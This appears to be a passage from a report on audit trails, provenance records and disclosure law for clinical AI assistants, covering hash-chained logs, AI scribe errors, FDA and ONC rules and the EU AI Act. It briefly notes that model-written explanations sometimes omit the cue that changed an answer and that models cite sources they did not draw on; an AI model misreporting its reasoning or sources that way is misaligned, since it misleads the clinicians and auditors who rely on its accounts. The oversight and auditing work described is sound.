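*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses an invented case to work out which records an investigation would need. A health system gives its primary care doctors NoteAssist, an assistant that drafts a summary of each visit and a follow-up plan. A committee has reviewed its test results and approved a limited rollout, expecting doctors to check every draft. Several months later, the patient safety office notices a cluster of patients whose abnormal blood tests or scans received late follow-up. In many of these cases, the doctor had used NoteAssist to draft the note.

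NoteAssist may have omitted recommendations, it may have applied general templates to patients they didn't fit, or doctors may have relied too heavily on its default plans. To tell these explanations apart, the safety team needs the following for each affected visit:

- the version of NoteAssist and of the underlying model
- the prompt template (the standing instructions that the software adds to every request) and the settings, such as how much randomness the model used
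- the material the model received, including test results and retrieved passages
- the draft, exactly as the model wrote it
- the doctor's edits and the signed note
- the approvals, including who extended the rollout, on what evidence and under what conditions

The draft and the doctor's edits are the most useful records for telling the possible explanations apart. If the draft lacked the follow-up and the doctor signed it unchanged, both the software and the review failed. If the doctor deleted the follow-up from the draft, a better model wouldn't have helped. Ojewale and colleagues observe that many organisations keep such details scattered across vendor documents, configuration files and email threads, which makes a reliable timeline hard to assemble.

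### Capturing, storing and querying events

The proposed audit trail has three layers. In the capture layer, small programs called emitters attach to tools the organisation already uses. An emitter writes a structured event whenever something relevant happens, for example when a training run ends, a new prompt template goes live or the assistant answers a request. People add their own events for approvals, waivers of a standard control and formal statements about matters such as data licences, and record the person responsible, the reason and the scope for each.

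The storage layer keeps all events in one append-only sequence. The events share identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, so an investigator can query them by identifier and date. The safety team could see which template was active on a given day and whether anyone had approved it beforehand. An organisation can also set rules, such as requiring an approval event before any deployment event.

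Ojewale and colleagues built part of this design as a small open-source Python library. It records training runs, datasets, requests to a running model and human approvals, and it can check whether someone has altered the log. Developers can attach it to common tools with a few lines of code, which supports the claim that such a trail is feasible.

The library does not show that the trail would solve the NoteAssist case. The sample log comes from example components, and Ojewale and colleagues leave how auditors would use such a trail to future research. For each request and response, the library stores a hash, which is a short code computed from the text, and optionally a brief preview. Someone who already has the draft can check it against the hash, but nobody can recover the draft from the hash. The full design allows for pointers to more detailed logs, which a hospital would need. Ojewale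 and colleagues also call for linking outputs to the decisions that followed, but none of the event types they name records what the doctor changed.

An audit trail shows the order of events but not their causes. If follow-ups started being missed after a new template was introduced, someone would still have to read the charts to find out whether the template was the cause.

### How a hash chain reveals an alteration

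A log is weak evidence if an administrator can edit it unnoticed. A hash chain makes edits detectable. It relies on a hash function H, which converts any text into a code of fixed length. The same text always produces the same code, a change of one character produces a completely different code, and nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same code. Each entry's hash covers the event and the hash of the entry before it:

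h(i) = H(h(i−1), event(i))

Suppose a patient's potassium was high, and the doctor signed a draft that postponed the repeat test. After the delay is discovered, someone edits the second entry so that the doctor appears to have corrected the plan. The hashes in the table are invented and shortened to four characters, whereas SHA-256, the function that Ojewale and colleagues use, produces 64.

| Entry | Original event | Stored hash | Event after the alteration | Recomputed hash |
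|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assistant drafts "repeat potassium at next visit" | 3fa1 | Unchanged | 3fa1 |
| 2 | Doctor signs the draft unchanged | 8c07 | Doctor changes "at next visit" to "within one week" and signs | 61b9 |
| 3 | Hospital switches to a new prompt template | d52e | Unchanged | 0e7d |

To check the log, an auditor recomputes every hash from the beginning. Entry 1 matches, but entry 2 now produces 61b9, while the log contains 8c07. If whoever altered entry 2 also replaces 8c07 with 61b9, the mismatch moves to entry 3, because its stored hash, d52e, depended on 8c07. Replacing d52e with 0e7d makes the whole chain consistent again. The auditor can then detect the alteration only if somebody else holds a copy of d52e.

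*BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a biosecurity screening system for AI agents, acknowledges this weakness in the system's log. An administrator with full control can rewrite the chain from any point. They can also delete the latest entries, because the remaining ones still form a valid chain. Ojewale and colleagues therefore claim too much when they write that replaying the chain confirms that nobody has truncated the log. The auditor also needs the latest hash and the number of entries from an independent source, so a hospital might send both to an outside body every night. Computing the hashes with a secret key gives some further protection, because someone who can edit the log but lacks the key can't repair the chain.

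A hash chain cannot reveal an event that nobody logged. If the software never recorded the retrieved passages, the chain will still be intact. A false entry also receives a valid hash, so "reviewed by doctor" passes the check even if the doctor didn't read the draft. A hospital can find some gaps by comparing the log with a separate count. If the health record system contains 1,000 notes that doctors wrote with the assistant and the log contains 940 drafting events, 60 drafts went unrecorded.

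Users can complicate the record of a conversation by deleting messages or by returning to an earlier question and continuing differently from there. *VCT* (2026), which proposes verifiable transcripts for chatbots, points out that ordinary secure logs do not capture such branches. If a doctor generates three drafts and uses the second, the log needs to record which one went into the chart.

These logs have several competing formats. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) lists several projects for AI agents and a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft combines SHA-256 chaining with optional digital signatures. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logging for high-risk systems but does not prescribe cryptographic protection.

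### A sample record for one answer

Two existing standards can describe how an answer came about. PROV, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), does this in terms of entities (things such as documents), activities (processes that use or generate entities) and agents (the people, organisations or software responsible). FHIR, a widely used standard for exchanging health records, divides those records into units called resources. Its Provenance resource, which builds on PROV, describes how a record came about, and its AuditEvent resource logs events such as someone opening a record.

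The table shows one possible mapping for the potassium case. All the values are invented.

| Item | Value | PROV | FHIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test result | Potassium 5.9 mmol/L, 12 March | Entity that the drafting *used* | Provenance: entity with the role "source" |
| Retrieved passage | Hospital protocol, version 7: "repeat within one week" (saved copy and hash) | Entity that the drafting *used* | Provenance: entity with the role "source" |
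| Template and settings | Template 14, temperature 0.3 | Entity that the drafting *used* | Provenance: entity with the role "source", linked to a stored file |
| Software | NoteAssist 3.1, with the exact model version | Agent | Provenance: agent, recorded as a device |
| Drafting | 12 March, 10:42 | Activity | Provenance: activity and time |
| Draft | "Repeat potassium at next visit" | Entity that *wasGeneratedBy* the drafting | Provenance: target |
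| Signed note | Same wording, 10:43 | Entity that *wasDerivedFrom* the draft | Second Provenance: target, with the draft as an entity in the role "revision" |
| Doctor | Name and staff number | Agent | Second Provenance: agent and signature |
| Later access | Safety reviewer opens the draft, 3 September | Activity | AuditEvent: action "read" |
| Rollout approval | Committee decision, adult primary care only | Entity | Link to the hospital's own audit trail |

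This record shows that the model had received the correct protocol, that its draft contradicted the protocol, and that the doctor signed a minute later. If template 14 turns out to be faulty, the hospital can also use the links to find every note that NoteAssist drafted with it and contact the patients.

FHIR has no dedicated field for a prompt template, so a hospital and its vendor would have to agree on where to store one. The approval concerns the whole deployment, so it doesn't belong in any one patient's chart.

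*Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (Laitinen Imanov, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses PROV for an earlier stage, the development of a clinical model. The records connect each saved version of the model to its training run, code and dataset, and a hash identifies each item. Such a record could extend the trail for the potassium note back to the training data. The worked example uses synthetic patient notes, so it tests the documentation scheme but not its use in a hospital.

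### Why running the question again is not enough

Storing only the question and running it again if a dispute arises may not reproduce the original answer. Many assistants use hosted models, which run on a vendor's computers, and the vendor can update or withdraw a model at any time without changing the product's name. Even an unchanged model can give a different answer on each run, as explained in earlier sections. The search can also return different passages if someone has added documents to the library or a web page has moved.

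A good answer from a repeat run therefore doesn't show that the original answer was good. Suppose NoteAssist omitted a necessary follow-up in 5% of its drafts for a certain kind of case. If investigators run one such case 20 times, there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that all 20 new drafts will include the follow-up. The stored draft shows directly what the doctor had on the screen.

A stored draft can't show whether the omission was a rare accident or a regular failure, or what would have prevented it. To find out, investigators need to rerun the case, preferably on the same model version with the saved inputs, changing one thing at a time. A hospital can ask its vendor to keep old versions available for an agreed period. If the model is open-weight, the hospital can archive the weights itself.

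The record should preserve the assistant's sources as carefully as its outputs. A web address shows only where the assistant looked, and the page may change before anyone checks it. A source snapshot contains the passage itself, the document version and the retrieval date. If only a hash is stored, auditors can use it to prove that the page has changed, but not to recover the earlier text. Auditors also need snapshots to judge past answers fairly. Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* that auditors should compare each consultation with the guideline in force on that day, and that this requires a dated collection of guideline versions.

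### Notes that begin as a conversation

An AI scribe records a consultation, transcribes it and turns the transcript into a draft note, which the doctor edits and signs. Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, stresses that the draft is therefore not a direct record of the visit. Each conversion can introduce an error, which a reviewer can detect only by comparing the output with its source. Without the audio, nobody can check the transcript. If the transcript is also missing, nobody can check the draft against the conversation, and if the draft is missing too, nobody can tell which words in the signed note the doctor wrote.

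Errors are common enough for such a record to matter. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations, some recorded in British and American practices and some written for the test. Of the 565 notes, 31.3% contained at least one verified failure. Many of the failures concerned allergies and medication, and some notes of telephone consultations presented the patient's history as findings of a physical examination. In one consultation, the doctor explicitly retracted a treatment, but two of the scribes recorded it as given.

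Two AI models decided which suspected errors counted toward the figure. They were instructed to refute every suspected error they defensibly could, and only 618 of the 5,898 they examined survived. A later reviewer might notice the impossible physical examination from the type of appointment, but couldn't tell an invented allergy from a real one without access to the conversation.

A transcript is imperfect evidence by itself. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, a 2025 comparison of six products, found that none consistently produced error-free transcripts or notes. In ConsultantLive's *AI Scribes Help Reduce Burnout, With Lee Schwamm, MD*, the physician Lee Schwamm mentions that some products let the doctor trace each phrase of a note to the transcript or audio. Doctors can no longer check a note against the audio once the recordings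 are gone.

In December 2025, Katherine Goodman and Daniel Morgan wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that most US institutions, and perhaps all, destroy the transcript of a visit once the doctor has finalised the note. This account of their article comes from *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), a summary by the patient group IPCSG. Goodman and Morgan based their estimate on conversations with colleagues and discussions in professional networks, because hospitals don't publish their policies. In the article's hypothetical example, a patient describes pain "like fire across the side" that hurts to touch but doesn't get worse with movement. The note records musculoskeletal back pain and a plan for physical therapy, but omits the details that could have suggested shingles without a rash.

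Vendors differ widely in what they keep and for how long. Commure keeps audio, transcripts and notes for six years, even if the user deletes them from the account, according to its *Data retention policy*. Twofold states that it processes audio in memory and never stores it on its servers. Under Athelas' *Scribe retention policy*, each medical practice can choose when automatic deletion starts, and nothing is deleted unless the practice chooses. Whether a hospital can investigate an old note may therefore depend on a default setting.

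### Using edits to see who wrote what

If a hospital keeps the AI draft as well as the signed note, software can compare them. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, did this for 62,811 note sections from a University of California pilot. They matched each draft sentence with the most similar sentence in the final note and scored the similarity. Sentences scoring 97 or more counted as unchanged, and those scoring from 75 up to 97 counted as replaced. Draft sentences without a match counted as dropped, and unmatched sentences in the final note counted as inserted. Clinicians dropped 216,199 sentences, replaced 52,542 and inserted 165,939, or about three dropped and three inserted per section.

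Many of the edits changed how certain the note sounded. Within replaced text, clinicians added words such as "likely" or "possibly" to 4,803 sections that had none and removed all such words from 3,135. Without the draft, a later reader can't tell whether "likely" reflects the doctor's judgement or the model's phrasing.

This method works for studying hedging, but an investigation needs an exact comparison. Changing "5 mg" to "50 mg" in a 60-character sentence still gives a typical character-based similarity score of about 99 out of 100, so the software would count the sentence as unchanged.

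In *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026), Cho, Guo and colleagues grouped 207 clinicians from the same university by how much they edited their AI drafts. Most made moderate changes, 28 made very large ones, and four changed almost nothing. The record can't show whether those four read their drafts carefully and agreed with them or signed without reading. It also can't show whether a doctor wrote an inserted sentence or pasted it from an earlier note.

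Recording who wrote each sentence of a note also protects later readers, including other AI systems. Slides published by the National Academies describe how an AI scribe's error can become "laundered history" when the next AI summary draws on the old note and treats the error as confirmed. If the record marks the erroneous sentence as unedited AI text, a later system or doctor at least has a reason to check it.

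### What the record costs

Patients bear the greatest privacy risk. A recording contains remarks that a doctor would leave out of a note, and *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* adds that it captures information about relatives and friends who never consented. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* values verbatim records because they preserve the patient's own account, but weighs this benefit against the duty to keep no more personal data than necessary and the risk of a security breach.

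Keeping some records carries the privacy risk without helping an investigation. ClearHealthCosts (2026) reports that therapists objected when SimplePractice, which makes software for therapy practices, announced that it would keep AI-generated session transcripts by default. Retention stayed off for clinicians who had used the tool before 16 June 2026 unless they opted in. SimplePractice removes identifying details from the transcripts and uses them to improve its product. A de-identified transcript can't resolve a dispute about a client's note, because nobody should be able to match the transcript with that client.

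Misrai and colleagues propose keeping audio only until the doctor has validated the transcript, or for a short fixed period of quality checks, and then deleting it. Auditors would work from pseudonymised transcripts, in which a code replaces the patient's name. This is a reasonable compromise, but in the NoteAssist case the delays surfaced after months, when the audio would already have been deleted. The hospital would have to do its accuracy checks on a sample of recordings before deleting them, and rely on transcripts for anything that came up later. It would also need to keep the key linking each code to a patient.

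Content can be deleted without breaking the hash chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system for controlling AI agents, which computes the chain from hashes of the sensitive content. When the retention period ends, the system erases the content, keeps the entry and logs the erasure. An auditor can still verify that the assistant gave an answer at a certain time, but can no longer read it. However, a hash can reveal short, predictable content. If the erased text was either "positive" or "negative", anyone with the hash can hash both words and see which one matches. Adding a secret random value before hashing, and erasing that value along with the text, prevents this.

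Storage is cheap. IPCSG mentions a health system that used scribes for more than 2.5 million visits in a year. If each visit lasted 15 minutes, the compressed speech would take up roughly 9 terabytes and the transcripts about 35 gigabytes. Protecting the data and making it searchable costs more, because a busy system can generate millions of events, as Ojewale and colleagues note.

The same logs can be used to monitor staff. A manager could rank doctors by how much they edit, and doctors might respond by making cosmetic changes to look careful, which would make the measure useless for safety research too. Misrai and colleagues want a body independent of line management to run audits. They also want learning kept separate from discipline, and clinicians to have a right to contest findings. Ojewale and colleagues add that the log should record each time someone views it.

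Vendors also have secrets, such as their prompts and training data. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that a vendor share a signed reference and a hash instead of the text. An investigator who later obtains the prompt can use the hash to check whether it is the one that was used. This fails if the vendor refuses to hand over the prompt or has lost it. Contracts can also prevent other hospitals from learning useful findings. Zhou and colleagues found that editing patterns differed between two scribes, but they withhold the products' names for contractual reasons.

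Hospitals appear to delete transcripts mainly to limit their legal exposure. A patient's lawyer could use a transcript that contradicts the signed note, and IPCSG explains that institutions keep transcripts long enough for editing but destroy them before lawyers would typically file a case. Deletion also carries legal risk, because patients increasingly record visits on their own phones, and a hospital without a transcript has nothing to counter such a recording. Misrai and colleagues point out that a transcript can also support a doctor whose reasoning followed the guidelines. The remedies IPCSG lists include laws that would keep transcripts out of malpractice cases, permanently or for a fixed period.

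In Epstein Becker Green's *Jim Flynn and Alaap Shah Quoted in Healthcare IT News*, Shah, a health lawyer, recommends keeping reviewed content in the medical record, drafts under a separate retention policy, and system logs in a technical file. For NoteAssist, the signed note would stay in the chart, and the template versions and approvals would go into the technical file. The hospital would have to keep the drafts for longer than it usually takes to discover harm. Storing them separately keeps the chart readable, but a court might still be able to demand them.

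## What developers and hospitals must disclose about clinical assistants

An assistant's drafts and logs don't show how the developer built and tested it, even if the hospital keeps all of them. The developer has to supply that information, and the law determines how much of it the hospital gets. In the United States, the most detailed disclosure rule ends on 28 December 2026, while the European Union has postponed its own until 2027 and 2028.

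### Decision support that is not a medical device

US law treats most software for diagnosis or treatment as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. In 2016 Congress exempted some clinical decision support (CDS), meaning software that gives health professionals information or recommendations about a patient's care. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the four criteria for the exemption:

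1. The software doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
2. It works with medical information, such as test results, guidelines and published studies.
3. It supports a professional's decision without directing it.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The fourth criterion works like a disclosure rule. A developer that discloses enough can stay outside device regulation if its product also meets the other three criteria. But the FDA doesn't review exempt products before sale, so in practice developers judge for themselves whether they have disclosed enough. The guidance isn't binding, so a developer may satisfy the criterion in another way.

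To see what the FDA recommends, suppose a doctor tells a chatbot about a 62-year-old man who takes amlodipine and still has a blood pressure of 158/94, and asks which drug to add. The chatbot recommends lisinopril first and chlorthalidone second, and links each to a guideline paragraph. It doesn't mention that the doctor left out the man's potassium level and kidney function, which matter for both drugs.

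| Item | What the FDA recommends showing | What the chatbot's answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Intended use, professional users and patient population | Nothing |
| Inputs | The patient data the software needs, how to obtain them and why they matter | Nothing, because the chatbot accepts any text |
| Method | The general approach in plain language, for example a review of trials or machine learning | The guideline, but not why lisinopril ranks first |
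| Data | Enough detail for the professional to judge whether the data represent their patients | The guideline's evidence, but not the model's training data |
| Validation | Results of clinical studies, including any groups in which performance is untested or varies widely | Nothing |
| Knowns and unknowns | Relevant facts about the patient, and any missing, corrupted or unexpected values | The blood pressure and current drug, but not the missing test results |

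The vendor could fill most of these gaps without changing the answer, because the FDA accepts the first five items in the product's labelling. The last item has to appear in the output because it differs from patient to patient. The FDA also advises developers to put the information most important to the decision first and provide further detail on request, so that professionals aren't overloaded.

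Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion no matter how much it discloses, because a professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its output. The FDA adds that automation bias, or over-reliance on automated suggestions, increases under time pressure. For example, a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease can avoid FDA enforcement, but one that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours can't, and a sepsis alarm is also a device.

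The FDA's examples show how much detail it expects. Software that lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease passes if it names the guidelines, explains how the patient's details match their criteria and indicates whether any expected information was missing from the record. Software that ranks depression treatments fails, even though it identifies its inputs, because it doesn't provide the full reports of the studies it relies on or identify the ones that best match the patient. A program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram also fails. Its developer discloses that it was trained on 100,000 cases from ten sites, but doctors can't see which inputs it considered, how the cases were distributed or which variables led to the recommendation.

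### What the criterion leaves unclear for chatbots

The depression example comes closest to a chatbot that cites studies. A link to a paywalled article might fail for the same reason, at least in a hospital without a subscription. A doctor who can open the article has something to review, but the FDA sets no minimum for how often citations must support the claims attached to them. Zhang and colleagues found that real quotations often support only part of a claim, and the guidance doesn't settle whether a product with that weakness lets a doctor review the basis of its recommendations.

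Claims that come from the model's weights are a harder problem. The FDA expects recommendations to rest on sources that the medical community recognises and accepts. In one of its examples, software still counts as a medical device because nobody can verify that its information comes from such sources. Abbas and colleagues found that models often attach citations to claims that came from their weights. If the cited guideline does state the claim, a doctor can still check it there, so the FDA's criterion may be satisfied even though the model didn't draw on the guideline. The guidance doesn't distinguish between a source the model used and one that only supports the claim.

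The FDA also wants professionals to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient. A program that matches records to guideline criteria can show which criteria the patient met. A language model can write a similar explanation, but in experiments with cues, such explanations sometimes omitted the cue that changed the answer.

Every FDA example describes software with a defined task, and none is a general chatbot. The same chatbot may get questions about both cholesterol and septic shock. The exemption depends on what the developer intends, and a developer can declare that its chatbot isn't for emergencies. But the guidance doesn't specify whether a declaration is enough when the chatbot answers emergency questions anyway. Many chatbots also serve both doctors and patients, and software that gives recommendations to patients remains a device, although the FDA chooses not to enforce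 its rules against some low-risk products.

Doctors also often want a single answer, such as a dose. The FDA considers software that gives a specific treatment directive to be a device, but it doesn't intend to enforce its device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies. A chatbot's developer can't know in advance which questions have only one appropriate answer.

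The FDA may yet write separate rules for generative AI. On 19 October, the American Hospital Association (AHA) sent the agency recommendations on possible frameworks, according to AHA News' *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices* (2026).

### Model cards in certified health records

A different US agency, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), certifies software that holds patients' records. Certification is voluntary, but Medicare payments depend on using certified software, and 99% of hospitals reported having it in 2024. ONC's HTI-1 rule required developers of this software to supply model cards for the predictive tools they included. A model card is a structured statement of a model's purpose, training data, tests and known limits. ONC calls its entries source attributes.

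According to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), ONC defines a predictive tool as any technology that supports decisions with a model that learned relationships from training data. The tool's output may be a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC health IT certification program* (2023) notes that the definition doesn't depend on the tool's risk or intended use. An assistant that recommends treatments inside the record would therefore need a card, but the same assistant in a separate browser tab would need one only if the record's developer supplied the assistant.

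ONC required one group of attributes for all decision support, including simple reminders based on a guideline, and a second group only for predictive tools. This selection draws on HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) and a later letter from California's attorney general.

| Tools | Source attributes |
|---|---|
| All decision support | Bibliographic citation; developer; funding source; release and revision dates; use of demographic data, social circumstances and health assessments |
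| Predictive tools only | Output; intended use, patients and users; uses outside its scope; known risks; training and test data; process for external validation |

From 31 December 2024, developers had to make this information available to users in plain language, on the screen or through a link. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged clinicians to tell their managers and software developers, "show me the source attributes!"

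A card can reveal a flaw that affects every patient. The California Department of Justice (2026) describes a widely used program that selected far fewer Black patients for extra care than it should have. The program used past healthcare costs as a measure of medical need, and Black patients tended to have lower costs because they had less access to care. If a card had stated that the program predicted cost, a hospital could have asked whether cost was a fair measure of need, though the card wouldn't have identified the patients who were wrongly passed over.

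A model card for a language model can state that the developer tested an assistant on adults, but it doesn't record what a doctor asked on 12 March, which passages the assistant retrieved or whether they supported the answer. The developer also supplies the card's contents and has an interest in presenting the product well. According to the California letter, Texas settled with a healthcare AI developer over false claims about its products.

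### The repeal of the model-card rule

On 29 December 2025, two days before the duty had been in force for a year, ONC proposed removing it in a rule known as HTI-5. The California Department of Justice summarises the agency's four reasons:

- Most clinical users lack the time or technical background to use the attributes, and ONC knew of no public evidence that a single doctor, nurse or administrator had ever opened one.
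- No published research showed that the rule had helped hospitals evaluate or use AI, and the expected savings had not appeared.
- Technology companies outside the certification programme sold similar products without having to meet the same requirement.
- Removing the burden would encourage innovation.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, objected to all four. His office has been investigating hospitals' use of algorithms since August 2022, and many of the hospitals it questioned relied on vendors' assurances that their tools were ethical and unbiased. Hospitals generally knew little about how vendors had built their models, and vendors often treated important details as trade secrets. Some hospitals had removed race from their data, but none of these reported checking whether the change affected bias. Bonta argued that if the cards were hard to use, ONC should improve them.

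He also cited the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. About 90% of the more than 150 members who responded to its March 2025 survey considered AI transparency important. The group has also introduced its own model cards in 36 health systems. These figures are evidence that hospitals want the information, but not that anyone used the cards HTI-1 requires. The survey also covered only the group's members, so it can't represent all hospitals.

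So neither side had evidence on how often people used the cards. The lack of published evidence after less than a year is a weak reason to conclude that nobody did, especially since developers were better placed than the public to count how often users opened a card. The number of clinicians who opened one is also a poor measure of its value, because a purchasing committee might read a card once, reject an unsuitable product and spare thousands of patients its errors. ONC's point about clinicians' time is stronger as an argument for moving the cards from the doctor's screen to the committee.

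ONC received more than 6,400 comments on the entire proposal, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*. The AHA, which supported much of the deregulation, asked ONC to keep the decision-support requirements unchanged. It also warned that removing the privacy and security criteria could shift cost and risk from developers to providers.

ONC has since finalised HTI-5. Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that the final rule appeared in the Federal Register on 28 October 2026 and takes effect on 28 December. ONC removed 14 certification criteria instead of the 34 it had proposed, and kept those on privacy and security. But it did remove every source attribute, along with the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. According to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly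 Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*, the agency relied on developers' reports that most clinical users hadn't engaged with this information. The developers may be right, but they also bore the cost of the requirement.

The repeal ends the requirement for AI model cards and an older one, predating HTI-1, to provide a bibliographic citation for ordinary decision support. A developer may still show which guideline a reminder comes from, but certification no longer depends on it. ONC kept a requirement that lets users give feedback on guideline-based tools, but this requirement doesn't cover predictive tools. Under HTI-1, each feedback record includes the tool, the action taken, the user and the date, so it documents an individual use.

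Hospitals still have some legal duties that the cards would have helped them meet. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in healthcare, and its regulations require providers to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use variables such as race, sex or age. HTI-1 required developers to disclose the use of these variables. Hospitals must now ask developers for that information or require it by contract. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reports that the rule as a whole is projected to save $1.5 billion. But Legal 500 notes that ONC expects developers to invest their savings in new technology, not to lower prices, so hospitals may have to do more checking without paying less for the tools.

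### High-risk assistants under the EU's AI Act

Developers can't gain an exemption under European law by showing the basis of a recommendation. Under the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, software that is itself a medical device is high-risk if the device rules require an outside body to assess it before sale. Those rules generally require this assessment for software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so an assistant sold for recommending drugs would usually be high-risk. Disclosing more might therefore exempt the blood pressure chatbot from device regulation in the United States, but not in Europe.

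Annex III of the Act also lists uses that are high-risk whether or not the software is a medical device, including sorting emergency patients by urgency and assessing who is eligible for public healthcare services. A scribe that only transcribes consultations usually falls outside both categories, as does a general chatbot that its developer doesn't offer for medical use. But a hospital that changes a general chatbot's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the developer's legal duties.

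For high-risk systems, the Act sets out five duties that matter to an auditor:

- Documentation. The developer prepares a technical file on the system's design, data and tests, and keeps it for authorities for ten years after putting the system on the market.
- Logging. The system automatically records events throughout its lifetime, so that others can identify risks and monitor how it operates.
- Information for users. The developer gives the hospital instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks and limits, and explain how to interpret its output and logs.
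- Log retention. The developer and the hospital each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.
- Explanation. People can ask for a clear account of the system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the main elements of that decision.

The logs the Act requires may not be enough to reconstruct a clinical assistant's answer, because the Act doesn't specify that they must contain the prompt, the retrieved passages or the draft. A developer might record only times, versions and errors. The six-month retention period may also be too short for a case like NoteAssist, where the harm was discovered late.

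The right to an explanation is narrower still, because it covers only the uses in Annex III. These include emergency triage, so a patient could use the right if a hospital relied on a triage system's output to send them to the back of the queue. The right doesn't cover a doctor's use of a diagnostic assistant that is high-risk only because it is a medical device, even though a wrong diagnosis can do just as much harm. EU data protection law gives patients some further rights, mainly when a decision is fully automated, but those rules usually don't apply when a doctor makes the final decision.

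None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for Annex III uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It postponed the duties for medical devices and other regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Systems on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt until their developers significantly change the design.

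The date for medical devices could matter much less. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a separate revision of the device regulations that would remove medical devices from the group to which the Act's high-risk duties apply directly. The duties would then apply to devices mainly through later rules under device law.

### Telling patients and reviewing AI-made records

Several US states have passed laws about what patients must be told. Under California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, clinics and hospitals that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters must include a notice that AI generated the message and explain how to reach a human. They can omit the notice if a licensed or certified professional has read and reviewed the message.

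The exemption gives hospitals a reason to review messages, but it means patients can't tell whether AI wrote a message that a doctor approved. An auditor who finds a message without a notice has to find out whether anyone reviewed it. A saved draft and the reviewer's name would help, but the law doesn't require the hospital to keep a separate record of the review.

Texas puts the duty on the individual practitioner. Under SB 1188, in force since September 2025, a practitioner who uses AI for diagnosis must tell the patient and must review all records created with AI to the standard set by the state medical board. Since January 2026, HB 149 has also required providers to disclose the use of AI in a patient's care by the time treatment starts, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. An auditor can learn from these notices that AI played some part in the care, but not which sentences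 of a note came from it.

General law can also apply to errors in an AI-drafted note. The California Department of Justice warns that using AI to draft notes, messages or medical orders that contain false or misleading information could violate state law, including when the errors come from racial stereotypes. To defend itself, a hospital would need to show what the assistant drafted and what the doctor changed.

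### Product-level and answer-level disclosure

The disclosure rules differ most in whether they cover the product or the individual answer. Most of the detailed disclosures describe the product, while the duties that apply to a particular patient often require little more than a notice.

| Regime | Who discloses or keeps records | What | For whom | Product or single answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
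| FDA's fourth criterion (recommended for exempt software) | Developer | Purpose, inputs, method, data and validation; knowns and unknowns | Health professional | Product, except for the knowns and unknowns, which concern the answer |
| HTI-1 (until 28 December 2026) | Developer of certified records | Source attributes | Users of the record | Product |
| EU technical file and instructions (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Developer | Design, data, tests, accuracy, risks and limits | Authorities receive the file, hospitals the instructions | Product |
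| EU logs (same dates) | Developer and hospital | Automatically recorded events | Mainly developer, hospital and authorities | Individual uses, but not necessarily the answer's text |
| EU right to explanation (Annex III uses, from December 2027) | Hospital or other user of the system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Affected person | Single decision |
| California AB 3030 | Clinic or hospital | Notice of AI authorship and a human contact | Patient | Single message |
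| Texas SB 1188 and HB 149 | Practitioner or provider | Use of AI | Patient | A patient's care, not a single answer |

None of these rules expressly requires anyone to link each claim to a source passage or to keep the unedited draft, so a hospital that wants either has to negotiate for it. The hospital can use the same contract to replace the lost model card by requiring the vendor to answer questions about the product, and the HTI-1 attributes still provide a list of what to ask. It could also require the vendor to keep the records needed to reconstruct the assistant's answers and to give notice before changing the model. A large health system may be able to insist on such terms, but a small practice will often have to accept the vendor's standard contract.

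## Auditing literature reviews and analyses done by an assistant

A literature review lists the articles that an assistant included, but not those it missed or rejected. Similarly, a research paper may present only one of dozens of analyses that the assistant ran. Checking each claim can't reveal these omissions. For example, a review might describe five trials of a drug correctly but omit six others that found no benefit.

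To check an assistant's review, a reader needs to see:

1. the exact queries and the date of each search
2. the databases, and whether the search covered full texts or only abstracts
3. the access rights, including which subscriptions the assistant could use and which websites blocked it
4. every article it included or excluded, with the reason
5. the passage behind each of those judgements

### A search for 102 known articles

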